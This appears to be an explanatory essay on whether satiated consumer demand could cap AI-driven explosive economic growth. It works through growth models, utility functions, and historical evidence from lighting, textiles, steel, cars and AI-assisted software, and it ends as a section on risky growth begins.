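# Demand satiation as a limit on AI-driven explosive growth

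## The argument that satisfied wants could stop explosive growth

Economists and AI forecasters usually define explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30%, it would double every two or three years, as Davidson (2021) explains in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. The usual argument for expecting such growth is that full automation would stop a shortage of workers from limiting production. Under full automation, machines could do every productive task, including building more machines. One objection is that demand could still limit growth. If people run out of things they want, it matters little how much the machines could produce.

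The objection becomes somewhat more persuasive when growth compounds. Understanding AI's *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth* points out that growth of 30% a year would make the world about 1,000 times richer within a generation. A household with a thousand times its present income is unlikely to buy a thousand refrigerators. In June 2025, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, challenged the forecasts in *Can AI solve Europe's problems?*, a post on Silicon Continent. The post begins from models by the research institute Epoch AI in which GDP grows by more than 20% a year once AI automates roughly 30% of tasks. In a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025), Garicano concludes that "Human demand has limits" because people use perhaps 100 times more artificial light than in 1800, not 40,000 times more.

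### Why full automation leads to explosive growth

The 30% figure is a convention. Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative" AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year, and her colleague Davidson followed up her work in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter definition, in which world output in a given year must exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. The growth rate has risen tenfold before, though slowly. In the historical series that Davidson uses, growth first passed 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

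Machines do not produce explosive growth today because firms cannot build more workers to use them. Davidson imagines a world that keeps making laptops. Output rises at first, as people become more productive, and then levels off because nobody is left to use more laptops. The richest economies have had to rely on better technology instead, and their income per person has risen by about 2% a year. A robot that can do anything a worker can would change this because it would replace both the laptop and the person using it.

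Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes the simplest model of such an economy, with one kind of machine and one kind of output. Each robot makes enough output in a year to build A new robots, so K robots make A × K in total. People consume part of this output and put a share s into new robots. The stock then gains s × A × K robots a year, which is a growth rate of s × A. Output is proportional to the stock, so it grows at the same rate.

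If s = 0.3 and A = 1, an economy with 1,000 robots produces 1,000 robots' worth of output in its first year, turns 300 into new robots and consumes 700. In the second year, it produces 1,300, turns 390 into new robots and consumes 910. Growth is 30% every year without any new inventions. The stock of robots is nearly 14 times its original size after ten years and about 700 times after 25. If a tenth of the robots break each year, growth drops to 20%, and A has to be about 1.33 to bring it back to 30%. Consumption also rises by 30% a year, and the model assumes that people want it.

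If A rises, growth accelerates. Suppose engineers make the robots 10% more productive every year while saving stays the same. A goes from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21, the growth rate goes from 30% to 33% to 36.3%, and after a little more than seven years it passes 60%. We have good reason to expect A to rise. Once labour no longer holds output back, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the profitable inventions are the ones that make machines more productive. If machines also do the research, extra output pays for extra research, which raises A again. Trammell thinks the ceiling on A is very high. He offers the octopus as a lower bound on that ceiling, since it is an intelligent animal that can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.

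Other models reach similar conclusions. Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. In one of their calculations, technology does not improve, and investment is split between AI workers and ordinary capital. At a saving rate of 20%, in line with the history of Western countries, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that can replace one worker costs no more than about $15,000. They estimate that cost at $15,000, based on hardware prices and a guess at how much computing a human brain does. That estimate only just meets the threshold, but they cautiously assumed that hardware prices stay constant.

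Natural resources could still limit growth, since nobody can build more land. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which resources earn 5% of income. Growth doesn't accelerate without end in that case, but output eventually grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, so technical progress of 1.5% a year would be enough for growth of 30%. Today, with machines earning about a third of income, the same formula gives a multiple of one and a half.

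### Measured growth when there are many goods

An economy with one kind of output needs no rule for adding things up. Real economies make many things at different rates, and statisticians have to combine them. Real GDP growth is in essence the average of all goods' growth rates, with each good weighted by its current share of spending. Trammell writes this, for consumption goods, as

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …

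where g₁ is the growth rate of the quantity of good 1 and σ₁ is its share of spending. To get from consumption to GDP, he counts what people would have consumed if they had saved nothing. The weights change from period to period as spending changes, and linking the successive growth rates gives a series that economists call chain-weighted real GDP.

Suppose people buy only machine-made meals and live concerts, and spend half their money on each. The quantity of meals grows by 40% a year and the number of concerts by 2%, so real GDP grows by 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%. Some years later, meals have become so cheap that they take only a tenth of spending. Meal output still grows by 40% a year, but real GDP now grows by 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%. Overall growth has slowed because spending has shifted towards goods whose productivity grows slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

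### Preferences, and what growth models assume about them

Whether spending drifts like this depends on what people want. Economists describe wants with a utility function, a formula that ranks bundles of goods by how much a person prefers them. Marginal utility, the satisfaction added by one more unit of a good, usually falls as the person gets more of it. In one of Trammell's examples, a quantity x of a good contributes 1 − e^(−x) to utility. The first unit adds 0.63, the second 0.23 and the fifth about 0.01. The total approaches 1 as x grows but never reaches it at any finite quantity.

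Most growth models avoid the complications by assuming that preferences are homothetic, which means that richer and poorer people facing the same prices divide their budgets in the same proportions. If a household with $30,000 a year spends a tenth of it on food, so does a household with $300,000. Some utility function U that represents these preferences satisfies U(kx) = kU(x), so multiplying every quantity in the bundle x by k multiplies its utility by k. Utility here only ranks bundles, so doubling it does not mean that anyone feels twice as satisfied. Nobody believes the assumption literally. Trammell remarks that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does.

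Growth economists assume that everyone has the same homothetic preferences because this gives "output" a definite meaning. Under this assumption, the spending-weighted average of growth rates equals the growth rate of the score U, and more real consumption always means a bundle that people prefer. The total gain is also the same whether a 1% gain from one good comes before or after a 2% gain from another. Trammell shows that both properties can fail once preferences differ between people or change with income.

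People with homothetic preferences who become 1,000 times richer at unchanged prices buy 1,000 times as much of everything, including refrigerators. A forecast of explosive growth from a model with such preferences is weak evidence against the demand objection, because the modeller assumed much of the objection away.

Preferences also affect the saving share s, since people who gain almost nothing from future consumption have little reason to build more robots for it. According to Trammell and Korinek, whether this effect prevents accelerating growth depends on the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%. If that percentage stays below some fixed limit and A keeps rising at a steady rate, the return on saving becomes so large that saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration. Growth fails to accelerate only if the percentage rises without limit,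 and quickly enough, as people get richer.

### The premises of the satiation argument

Satiation is the point at which more of a good adds nothing, or almost nothing, to a person's satisfaction. Getting from there to a limit on economic growth takes several steps, and the people who raise the objection in public rarely spell them all out. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. **Wants for any fixed set of goods are bounded.** However much of those goods people consume, their satisfaction only approaches a ceiling.
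2. **Spending moves to goods that machines cannot multiply.** As machine-made goods become cheap and plentiful, people spend more of their money on things such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and human company.
3. **New goods do not keep demand open.** Inventions do not go on creating fresh wants that machines can then supply on an ever larger scale.
4. **Relative wants do not keep demand open either.** The wish to have more than other people does not absorb an ever-growing volume of machine output.
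5. **No other buyer takes up the output.** Governments, firms and investors do not buy what satisfied consumers leave.

If all five hold, growth slows, however productive the machines become.

Light shows how limited demand for a good is connected to shifts in spending. In Garicano's example, which Alex Imas retells in the essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the real price of light falls by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. If people responded by using 100 times as much light, their spending on it would have fallen to 1/400 of its earlier level. An industry with such a small share of spending has little effect on the economy's average growth rate, however fast the industry grows.

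But light is only one good, and the premise about bounded wants has to cover everything on sale at a given time. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell offers a starker case of a steppe people whose only consumption good is the horse, which they ride, milk and skin. Five horses are better than one, but on a plausible view of people's preferences, no number of horses would make a herder as well off as a middle-class American is now.

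That American has goods the herder never had, so the argument needs a premise about invention. Imas lists air conditioning, international travel, cosmetic surgery and video games as goods that earlier generations did not imagine wanting. Each new good can raise the level of consumption at which people's wants are satisfied. For satiation to limit growth in the long run, new goods must eventually stop appearing, stop mattering enough, or be ones that machines cannot make in bulk.

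Rivalry could renew demand even if no new products are invented. Relative wants depend on how what one has compares with what others have. A person who wants the largest house in the street, for example, is satisfied only until a neighbour builds a larger one. Some of these wants are for positional goods, which people value for rank or exclusivity, so not everyone can have more of them at once. The argument holds only if such rivalry does not set off an endless race for things that robots can build.

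The argument needs the last premise because consumers are not the only buyers in an economy. Even when every household has plenty, armies and laboratories may want more robots, and so may investors who plan to use them to build still more.

Imas tells a parable, suggested by Tom Cunningham, in which none of these outlets exists. An island has 100 workers, ten owners of capital and two goods, fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten of each per day, and nobody invents a third good, competes with a neighbour or buys for any purpose except eating. Machines take over the fishing and then the harvesting. The workers lose their wages and can buy nothing, so demand falls to the owners' 200 units a day. The machines could produce 10,000, so the owners have no reason to build more. The workers are still hungry, so the parable is as much about who receives the income as about satiation. Imas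 doubts that a real economy would shrink in this way.

### Production, measured GDP and welfare

On the island, physical production stops growing because nobody orders more. In the economy of meals and concerts, meal production keeps growing explosively and only the measured average slows down. A prediction that satiation will cap growth could mean either outcome, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In the second case, counts of meals, robots or energy use would show explosive growth in the same years that official GDP figures looked fairly ordinary.

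GDP and welfare can move in different directions. In his interview with Epoch AI, Garicano supposes that AI makes medical and legal services free. Someone in a Ghanaian village who had no access to a good doctor would now have one, and welfare would rise a great deal. But GDP counts price times quantity, so the free services would add nothing to it. People in those professions may also lose their work, so total GDP could fall for a time while most people's lives improve. Trammell's herders are in the opposite position. If doubling everything they consume counts as doubling consumption, their measured consumption can rise for ever as their herds grow, but they will never live as well as people who have antibiotics and a telephone.

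## What it means for a want to be satiated

A herder with plenty of horses might refuse another because it would be a nuisance, accept it and hardly notice the difference, or turn it down because he would rather have a telephone. Each reaction could look like satiation, but preferring a telephone is evidence only about his demand for horses, not about his wants as a whole.

### A bliss point, a ceiling and a single good

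A bliss point is a quantity beyond which more of a good makes a person worse off. Sun and Tian (2025), in *Utilization burden*, derive one by subtracting the burden of consuming from the benefit. In their illustrative formula, utility is

U = m − 0.02m²/q

where m is the quantity consumed and q is its quality. At a quality of 1, ten units give a utility of 8 and 25 units give 12.5, which is the maximum. Thirty units give only 12, and at 50 the burden cancels the whole benefit. Somebody who already has 25 units would turn down a 26th even as a gift. Better quality lightens the burden and so moves the bliss point. If q rises to 2, the best quantity is 50 units, with a utility of 25.

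Under bounded utility, by contrast, more always helps a little. Trammell writes the utility from a quantity c of a good as

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ)/(1−θ), with θ > 1

Here ū is the ceiling, θ sets how quickly marginal utility falls, and c̄ is a constant that makes utility zero when consumption is zero. If θ is 2 and both constants are 1, the formula simplifies to u(c) = c/(1 + c). One unit then gives a utility of 0.5, nine units give 0.9 and 99 units give 0.99. The 90 units between nine and 99 add 0.09, and the next 900 add 0.009. Someone with these preferences would always accept another free unit, but once they had many, they would give up almost nothing to get one more.

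A person can also be close to the ceiling for one good and far from it for another. Trammell's example has food (f) and string quartets (s), and total utility is the sum of the two. With the simplified formula, that gives

U = f/(1 + f) + s/(1 + s)

Suppose people start with one unit of each. An extra unit of either is worth the same to them, so the prices are equal and each good takes half of their spending. Food output then rises to 99 units while quartets stay at one. An extra unit of food now adds 1/2,500 as much utility as an extra quartet, so its relative price falls to match. Food's share of spending drops from 50% to about 4%. These people have nearly all the food they could want, but they would still pay a good deal for more music. The effect on growth depends on how fast the supply of music can rise.

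### The limits of bodies and hours

The body is the most obvious reason to expect limits. Sun and Tian argue that every good has a "utilization burden", the physical and mental strain of getting satisfaction from it. Food has to be digested, books take concentration, and too much sun damages the skin. Higher quality can reduce the burden but not remove it, since, as they point out, people still have to swim in a better pool.

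Consuming also takes time. Gary Becker's *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965) models households as combining the goods they buy with their own time. The full cost of a film is then the ticket price plus the value of the time spent watching it. For a viewer who values an hour at $20, a two-hour film with a $10 ticket has a full cost of $50. Making the ticket free lowers that by only a fifth, to $40. Staffan Linder's *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970) argues that in rich societies, time to enjoy goods becomes scarce, because rising productivity makes goods more plentiful but doesn't lengthen the day.

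Limited time only partly limits how much a person can consume. It caps the number of films they can watch but not the resources that go into each one, and a very rich viewer might commission a film just for themselves. Some goods also take up hardly any of their owner's time, such as a house that is heated and lit all day while nobody is in it.

### Artificial light

Garicano says the price of light fell 40,000-fold while its use rose 100-fold, which would make light a striking case of satiation in a single good. His price figure is about right if we measure price in hours of work, but his figure for use is much too low.

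Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the price of light itself, whereas most price series track the fuel or the lamp. His standard quantity is 1,000 lumen-hours, which a 60-watt bulb gives off in about an hour and a half. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* reports his estimates of the work needed to buy that much light: 5.4 hours in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours (under half a second) in 1992, a total fall of about 45,000-fold.

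Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, find that the inflation-adjusted price of light in Britain fell about 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000. The price in hours of work fell further because income per head rose about 15-fold over the same period, so an hour of work bought more of everything. Official statistics missed most of the fall in price. Nordhaus calculates that traditional price indexes overstate the growth in light's price by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, and so understate the growth in output.

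The consumption record fits Garicano's guess less well. *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006), an earlier paper by Fouquet and Pearson, estimates that British use of light had risen 6,500-fold per head and 25,000-fold in total by 2000. Their 2012 paper raises the total to 40,000-fold, the increase that Garicano ruled out, though part of that rise came from Britain's population nearly quadrupling.

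These numbers are rough because nobody metered light in 1800. Fouquet and Pearson estimate how much of each fuel went into lighting and multiply it by the efficiency of that period's lamps. The gap between their two totals gives some idea of the uncertainty. But for Garicano's figure to be right, their estimate of light use per person would have to be 65 times too high.

With the correction, light shrank much less as a share of the economy. On Garicano's figures, spending on light would have dropped to 1/400 of its old level. On the British figures from the 2006 paper, people spent roughly twice as much on light in 2000 as in 1800, after inflation, while their incomes rose 15-fold. Light's share of income therefore fell to about a seventh of its 1800 level, or about a quarter if we use the higher total in the 2012 paper.

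| Britain, 1800–2000 | Change |
|---|---|
| Price of light, adjusted for inflation | Down about 3,000-fold |
| Income per head | Up 15-fold |
| Light used per head | Up 6,500-fold |
| Light used in total | Up 25,000-fold or 40,000-fold |

The timing does suggest some movement towards satiation. During the nineteenth century the price fell more than 30-fold and total use rose 500-fold. During the twentieth century the price fell about another 100-fold, but use rose only about another 80-fold, even though people were also becoming much richer. Fouquet and Pearson measure the change with elasticities, the percentage change in use when income or price rises by 1%. The income elasticity reached 3.5 and the price elasticity −1.7 between the 1840s and the 1890s, and both then shrank quickly. Fouquet (2014), in *Long run demand for energy services*, finds that income elasticity generally rose and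 then fell for home heating and passenger transport too.

Jeff Tsao and Paul Waide dispute that demand for light has weakened in this way. Using data from six continents, they proposed in 2010 that light use per head is proportional to income and inversely proportional to price at every stage of development. Fouquet and Pearson think elasticities are unlikely to be constant, and their own figures support this. Under Tsao and Waide's rule, a 15-fold rise in income and a 3,000-fold fall in price would have raised British use per head 45,000-fold, about seven times the recorded increase. Demand therefore did lag behind the rule, but by much less than Garicano supposed.

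The economist Arnold Kling has a different objection to the example. In a column that New Savanna reprinted, he argues that light is a poor guide to AI because better lamps were not a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity across the economy. Electric motors were one, and Kling gives AI a 90% chance of being one too. He accepts that productivity in some sectors grows faster than demand, and names food and material goods as the classic cases. But his objection limits how far the example applies to AI. A Victorian family with enough light could spend its next shilling on travel or furniture. If AI makes nearly everything cheap, the question is whether families will run out of other things to buy.

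### Cotton, steel and cars

Demand weakened much more sharply in the American cotton textile, steel and car industries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) set out to explain why employment in these industries grew for decades while machines were replacing labour, and then collapsed. The data, which Bessen describes in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, cover up to 200 years of employment, output per worker and consumption per head.

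During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold. Consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed more workers even though each made far more cloth. In the twentieth century, demand no longer kept pace with productivity. American mills weaving broad cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of the losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand.

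His estimates of the price elasticity, given here as positive numbers, show how far demand weakened:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Halving the price of cotton cloth would have more than quadrupled sales at the 1810 elasticity but raised them by only a little over 1% at the 1995 elasticity.

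Bessen explains the decline by ranking the uses of a good. A family values its first set of clothes highly and curtains less. It buys cloth for every use that is worth more than the price. Suppose the values of its uses are spread evenly between zero and $10 a yard. The price elasticity at a price of p dollars is then p/(10 − p). At $8 a yard, the family buys cloth for only a fifth of its uses, and a 1% price cut raises its purchases by 4%. At $5, the same cut raises them by 1%. At $1, the family already buys cloth for nine-tenths of its uses, and the cut raises purchases by about 0.1%. If prices fall in step with productivity, employment grows while the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks once it is below 1.

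Falling prices did more than rising incomes to satiate demand. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per head rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold and the price of cloth fell about a thousandfold. Consumption also took off after particular inventions: the power loom reached American mills in 1814, steelmakers adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and Ford started its assembly line in 1913. If AI makes a good very cheap, demand for it could therefore be satiated well before its buyers are rich. Bessen expects that markets for services such as finance and health care, where demand may still be highly elastic, could become saturated within a few decades if AI cuts their costs quickly.

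His model fits the history closely, accounting for over 98% of the variation in demand in each industry. This does not prove that demand has a ceiling, because the formula assumes one. He also calls the elasticities "very rough estimates". The model leaves out close substitutes. A carmaker that switches from steel to aluminium buys less steel, but that does not mean it has all the metal it wants. Similarly, families who stopped buying more cotton still wanted other goods, such as cars.

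### Other reasons why sales stall

People may buy little of something because they cannot afford more, so low consumption does not show that a want is satiated. Most people in Britain spent their nights in near-complete darkness before the mid-eighteenth century. Lighting use later surged, partly because poorer households became able to buy kerosene from the 1860s and gas from coin-operated meters in the 1890s.

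How people respond to a lower price can show whether money was the obstacle. Fouquet and Pearson cite research on poor households in rural India in the 1990s, which used so much more light after getting more efficient lighting that they lost between 50% and 200% of the expected energy saving. A loss above 100% means they used more energy than before. For household lighting in general, a literature review put the loss at 5–20%. The Indian households clearly wanted more light than they had been buying, just as the workers in Imas's island parable wanted more food than they could buy.

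A production bottleneck can also hold down sales. Garicano's post on Silicon Continent is mostly about limits of this kind. European rules, for instance, require human pilots on the flight deck at all times, although automatic systems can handle most of a flight. An airline could run short of pilots while travellers still wanted more seats. Prices help distinguish a bottleneck from satiation. In a bottleneck, the scarce item stays expensive and customers wait for it, whereas sellers whose buyers have had enough cut prices and still have stock left over.

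Output may also grow slowly because people choose free time over work. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* notes that as societies have grown richer, people have retired earlier and worked shorter weeks. It cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who argues that higher productivity need not mean much faster growth if households then work less. Someone who takes Fridays off may still want a bigger kitchen, but not enough to work Fridays for it. Bessen's model includes this choice, since the consumer weighs each use of cloth against the leisure given up to pay for it. Under full automation, shorter hours would no longer reduce output, because machines would do the work, and the extra free time would loosen the limit on consumption that worried Linder.

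### More code but no more users

Recent evidence on software is harder to interpret. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. It combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on which AI tools each developer used. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would not be using AI privately.

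Developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (bundles of related changes to a program) and wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

The gap between code and releases looks like a bottleneck. People still have to review changes and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. This elasticity measures how readily one input can replace another, and a value this far below 1 means that a shortage of either holds up the whole. If the two inputs had equal weight, output Y would depend on the AI's work X and human effort H as

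Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1 and X then grows without limit, Y rises by only about 26%. We can therefore explain why 17 times as much code led to 30% more releases without assuming a shortage of demand. A delay may also explain part of the gap. Quartz (2026) notes that code can take weeks or months to ship and autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025.

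Satiation is a more plausible explanation for the gap between releases and use. The researchers also counted new programs in four large marketplaces. From mid-2025, the number rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose a little in Google Play, and hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users.

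Limited attention is a better explanation than lack of income or a shift towards leisure. Lack of income is unlikely to be the reason, since many apps are free, and a shift towards leisure would give people more time for apps. Someone who already fills their spare hours with a phone has little time for another app, even a free one, and Becker's full cost of using it would be almost entirely time.

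Demirer and colleagues suggest two other explanations: the additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover and adopt good ones. They say their data cannot distinguish between the two. Poor quality is plausible given research they cite on books, which found that language models tripled the number of new titles on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Low readership of bad books would not show that demand for good ones is satiated.

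The study's measure of use also covers only new apps, so people may have spent more time with older ones that AI helped to improve. It leaves out software that companies buy or write for themselves, whose use isn't limited by people's spare time. If the obstacle is that people haven't found the new apps yet, use of them should catch up over the next few years. The case for satiation would be stronger if excellent, well-known new apps drew users only by taking time away from other software.

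## Why bounded utility alone does not stop growth

Consumption can grow explosively forever even if the first premise of the satiation argument holds completely, meaning that there is only one consumption good, nobody invents another, and the satisfaction people can get from it has a ceiling. Whether it does depends on how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises, because that determines how much people save, and their savings pay for the robots.

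### How households trade present for future consumption

Suppose a household can invest at a constant return r, so that one unit saved today becomes 1 + r units next year. In the robot economy, r is the number of robots each robot builds in a year, minus the fraction of robots that break. The household is also somewhat impatient, so it values satisfaction next year at 1/(1 + p) of the same satisfaction now, where p is its rate of impatience.

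Write u′(c) for marginal utility when consumption is c. Saving one more unit costs the household u′(c₀) today. Next year it gets 1 + r extra units, each worth u′(c₁), and impatience shrinks the total by a factor of 1 + p. If the gain is larger than the cost, the household should save more. As it does so, present consumption falls and future consumption rises, so the cost goes up and the gain goes down until they are equal:

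u′(c₀) = u′(c₁) × (1 + r)/(1 + p)

Economists call this the Euler equation. If returns compound continuously instead of once a year, it simplifies, and marginal utility has to fall at the rate r − p. With a return of 50% and impatience of 2%, that rate is 48% a year.

To turn this into a growth rate for consumption, let η be the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%. Economists call η the curvature of the utility function. Then

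growth of consumption = (r − p)/η

If curvature is 2, each 1% of growth in consumption lowers marginal utility by 2%, so consumption has to grow half as fast as marginal utility falls.

### Two ceilings and a bliss point

Power utility with a curvature of 2 is u = ū − 1/c, where ū is the ceiling. Marginal utility is 1/c², and curvature is 2 at every level of consumption. If r is 50% and p is 2%, consumption therefore grows at 24% a year forever. With continuous compounding, consumption multiplies by 1.27 each year, slightly short of the usual threshold for explosive growth. A return of about 55% would reach that threshold.

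The household goes on saving 48% of its income however rich it gets, even close to the ceiling on its utility, because the return on saving makes up for the fall in marginal utility. After 30 years, it consumes about 1,300 times as much as at the start, and the satisfaction from an extra unit has fallen by a factor of 1.8 million. But a unit saved at the start has by then grown into 3.3 million units. Impatience cuts their value by 45%, to the equivalent of 1.8 million, which is just enough to offset that fall.

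The ceiling itself makes almost no difference here. Growth is 48% under logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of exactly 1 and no ceiling, and 47.5% under power utility with a curvature of 1.01, which has a ceiling.

Exponential utility, u = 1 − e^(−ac), also has a ceiling, but with it the growth rate falls over time. Marginal utility is a × e^(−ac), so each extra unit of consumption reduces it by the same proportion, however much the household already consumes. For marginal utility to fall at the rate r − p, consumption has to rise by a fixed amount each year, (r − p)/a. If a = 2, that amount is 0.24 units, so a household that starts with one unit begins with growth of 24%. Growth falls to 2.4% when consumption reaches 10, after about 37 years, and to 0.24% when it reaches 100, after four centuries. The household puts 0.48 units into new robots every year, so as its income grows, the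 share it saves falls from about a third at the start to less than half a percent when consumption reaches 100.

The two functions differ in how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles from 10 to 20, marginal utility falls by a factor of 4 under the power function and by a factor of nearly 500 million under the exponential one.

If utility has a bliss point, consumption stops growing there. In Sun and Tian's formula with a quality of 1, the marginal utility of consuming m units is 1 − 0.04m, which reaches zero at 25 units. The Euler equation still applies below that point, and a household that can afford to follow it reaches 24.8 units within ten years. Further growth in the stock of robots is then almost useless to it as a consumer.

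| Years from start | Power utility, curvature 2 | Exponential utility, a = 2 | Bliss point at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.4 | 24.8 |
| 20 | 122 | 5.8 | 25 |
| 40 | 14,800 | 10.6 | 25 |

After ten years, the household with the bliss point consumes more than the others. Its marginal utility hardly falls over the first few units of consumption, so it has a strong incentive to raise its consumption quickly over that range.

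For increasing utility functions like the first two, utility must have a ceiling for growth to fade, but a ceiling alone is not enough. At a constant return, growth fades to nothing only if curvature rises without limit, and any of these functions whose curvature does so has a ceiling. Power utility can have a ceiling without its curvature rising, so growth need not fade.

If machines keep improving, as Trammell and Korinek assume, the return keeps rising. Take a return that starts at 50% and rises by a tenth of its value each year. Under power utility, consumption growth accelerates. Under exponential utility, the annual addition to consumption, which is fixed when the return is constant, now rises with the return. Consumption growth falls from 24% a year towards 10%, the rate at which the return is rising, and stays there. Even this household's consumption would therefore grow explosively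 if the return rose by 30% a year, but machines would have to keep improving at that pace indefinitely.

### Which function people resemble

At a consumption of 1, the power and exponential households both have a curvature of 2 and choose growth of 24%. Measuring people's curvature at one level of consumption therefore can't show which household they resemble. A better test is to measure how their behaviour changes as they get richer.

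The exponential household saves about 32% of its income when it consumes one unit, but only 5% at ten units and 0.5% at a hundred. Real households seem to save a larger share as they get richer. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Berg and colleagues which emphasises that people who live mainly on income from capital save a larger share than people who live mainly on wages. This is evidence against exponential utility, but it isn't decisive, because rich people may save for reasons that have little to do with their own future consumption. A wish to stay ahead of others, for example, could keep even the exponential household building robots.

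Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use interest rates and the Euler equation to estimate how marginal utility has changed in the United States. They assume impatience of 1% a year and a safe return equal to the Treasury bill rate plus one percentage point. After inflation, that return averaged 0.9% a year between 1940 and 2024. The marginal utility of an inflation-adjusted dollar therefore barely changed, rising by about 0.1% a year, while consumption grew by around 2% a year. If the set of goods had been fixed and utility had a curvature of 2, people would have required a 5% return to choose that much consumption growth.

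On these figures, the value of extra spending has fallen much more slowly than bounded utility from a fixed set of goods would imply. We can infer little from this about how quickly the marginal utility of any one good falls, because Americans in 2024 could buy many things that did not exist in 1940. Trammell and Jones think new and better goods are the natural explanation. Raising the interest rate in their estimate by one percentage point makes estimated marginal utility fall one point faster each year.

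Nobody has observed people consuming a thousand times today's average with only today's goods to buy, so the case for exponential utility has to rely on arguments about the limits of people's bodies and time. Those arguments are strong for food but much weaker for houses.

### Taking the gains as free time

Falling marginal utility could also slow growth by making people work less. Open Philanthropy commissioned Davidson's 2021 report and published reviews alongside it, and one reviewer made this argument at length. The reviewer was probably Dietrich Vollrath, who is on the list of reviewers. In *Fully Grown*, Vollrath counts rising leisure among the causes of slower American growth.

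The reviewer imagines that productivity rises by 30% a year and that a third of the gain reaches workers. Real wages then grow by 10% a year and double roughly every seven years. Someone who starts work at 21 could live four times as well by 35, and might retire. Others might work 15 hours a week, or travel every second year. If hours and other inputs fall as fast as productivity rises, output does not grow. Partly for this reason, the reviewer puts the chance of explosive growth in output at about zero, compared with perhaps 20% for productivity. The other reason is that spending would shift to slow-growing goods.

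Bounded utility does give people a reason to cut their hours. With a curvature of 2, an extra hour of work at wage w and consumption c is worth w/c². Suppose an hour of free time is always worth the same to the worker. If the wage quadruples and hours stay the same, consumption quadruples too, and the extra hour's pay is worth only a quarter as much as before. The worker then cuts a 40-hour week to 20 hours, at which point consumption is double its original level and an extra hour's pay is again worth as much as an hour of free time. Wage growth of 10% a year thus becomes consumption growth of about 5%. This probably overstates the cut in hours, since free time presumably becomes less valuable as people get more of it.

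Stopping growth completely would require far larger cuts in working hours. If labour were the only input, hours would have to fall by 23% a year to offset productivity growth of 30% a year. A 40-hour week would shrink to less than three hours in ten years, leaving hardly any hours to cut.

Full automation weakens the argument further. Trammell and Korinek write output in its simplest form as

Y = AK + BL

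where AK is what the machines produce and BL is what people produce. Suppose that machines account for 90 units out of 100 and people for ten. If everybody halves their hours, output falls by 5%. After ten years of 30% growth in the number of machines, they produce about 1,240 units. If everyone then stops working, output falls by less than 1%. Today, by contrast, labour earns about two-thirds of income, and a 10% cut in hours would lower output by roughly 7%.

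Leisure would matter more if robots could build robots unaided but consumption goods still needed human work. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy of this kind in which labour always earns the same share of the consumption sector's income. If that share is two-thirds and the stock of robots grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by only 10%. Halving working hours once would lower consumption by 37%, but consumption would then keep growing by 10% a year. People would have to cut their hours by about 15% every year to stop that growth. Trammell and Korinek regard the constant share as a special case, but it shows that a shorter working week mostly lowers the level of output, and that hours must keep falling to lower the growth rate.

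In an exchange with the reviewer, Davidson raised the case where output depends on machines alone. The reviewer agreed that such an economy was probably possible eventually, but thought people might then choose to own fewer machines, since a family can use only so many robot servants. The argument then depends on demand for goods and no longer on how many hours people work.

### Refusing dangerous growth

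People who gain little from extra consumption have less reason to risk their lives for it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much danger a society should accept if AI could make it much richer but might also kill everyone. His answer depends heavily on the curvature of the utility function, which is how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer.

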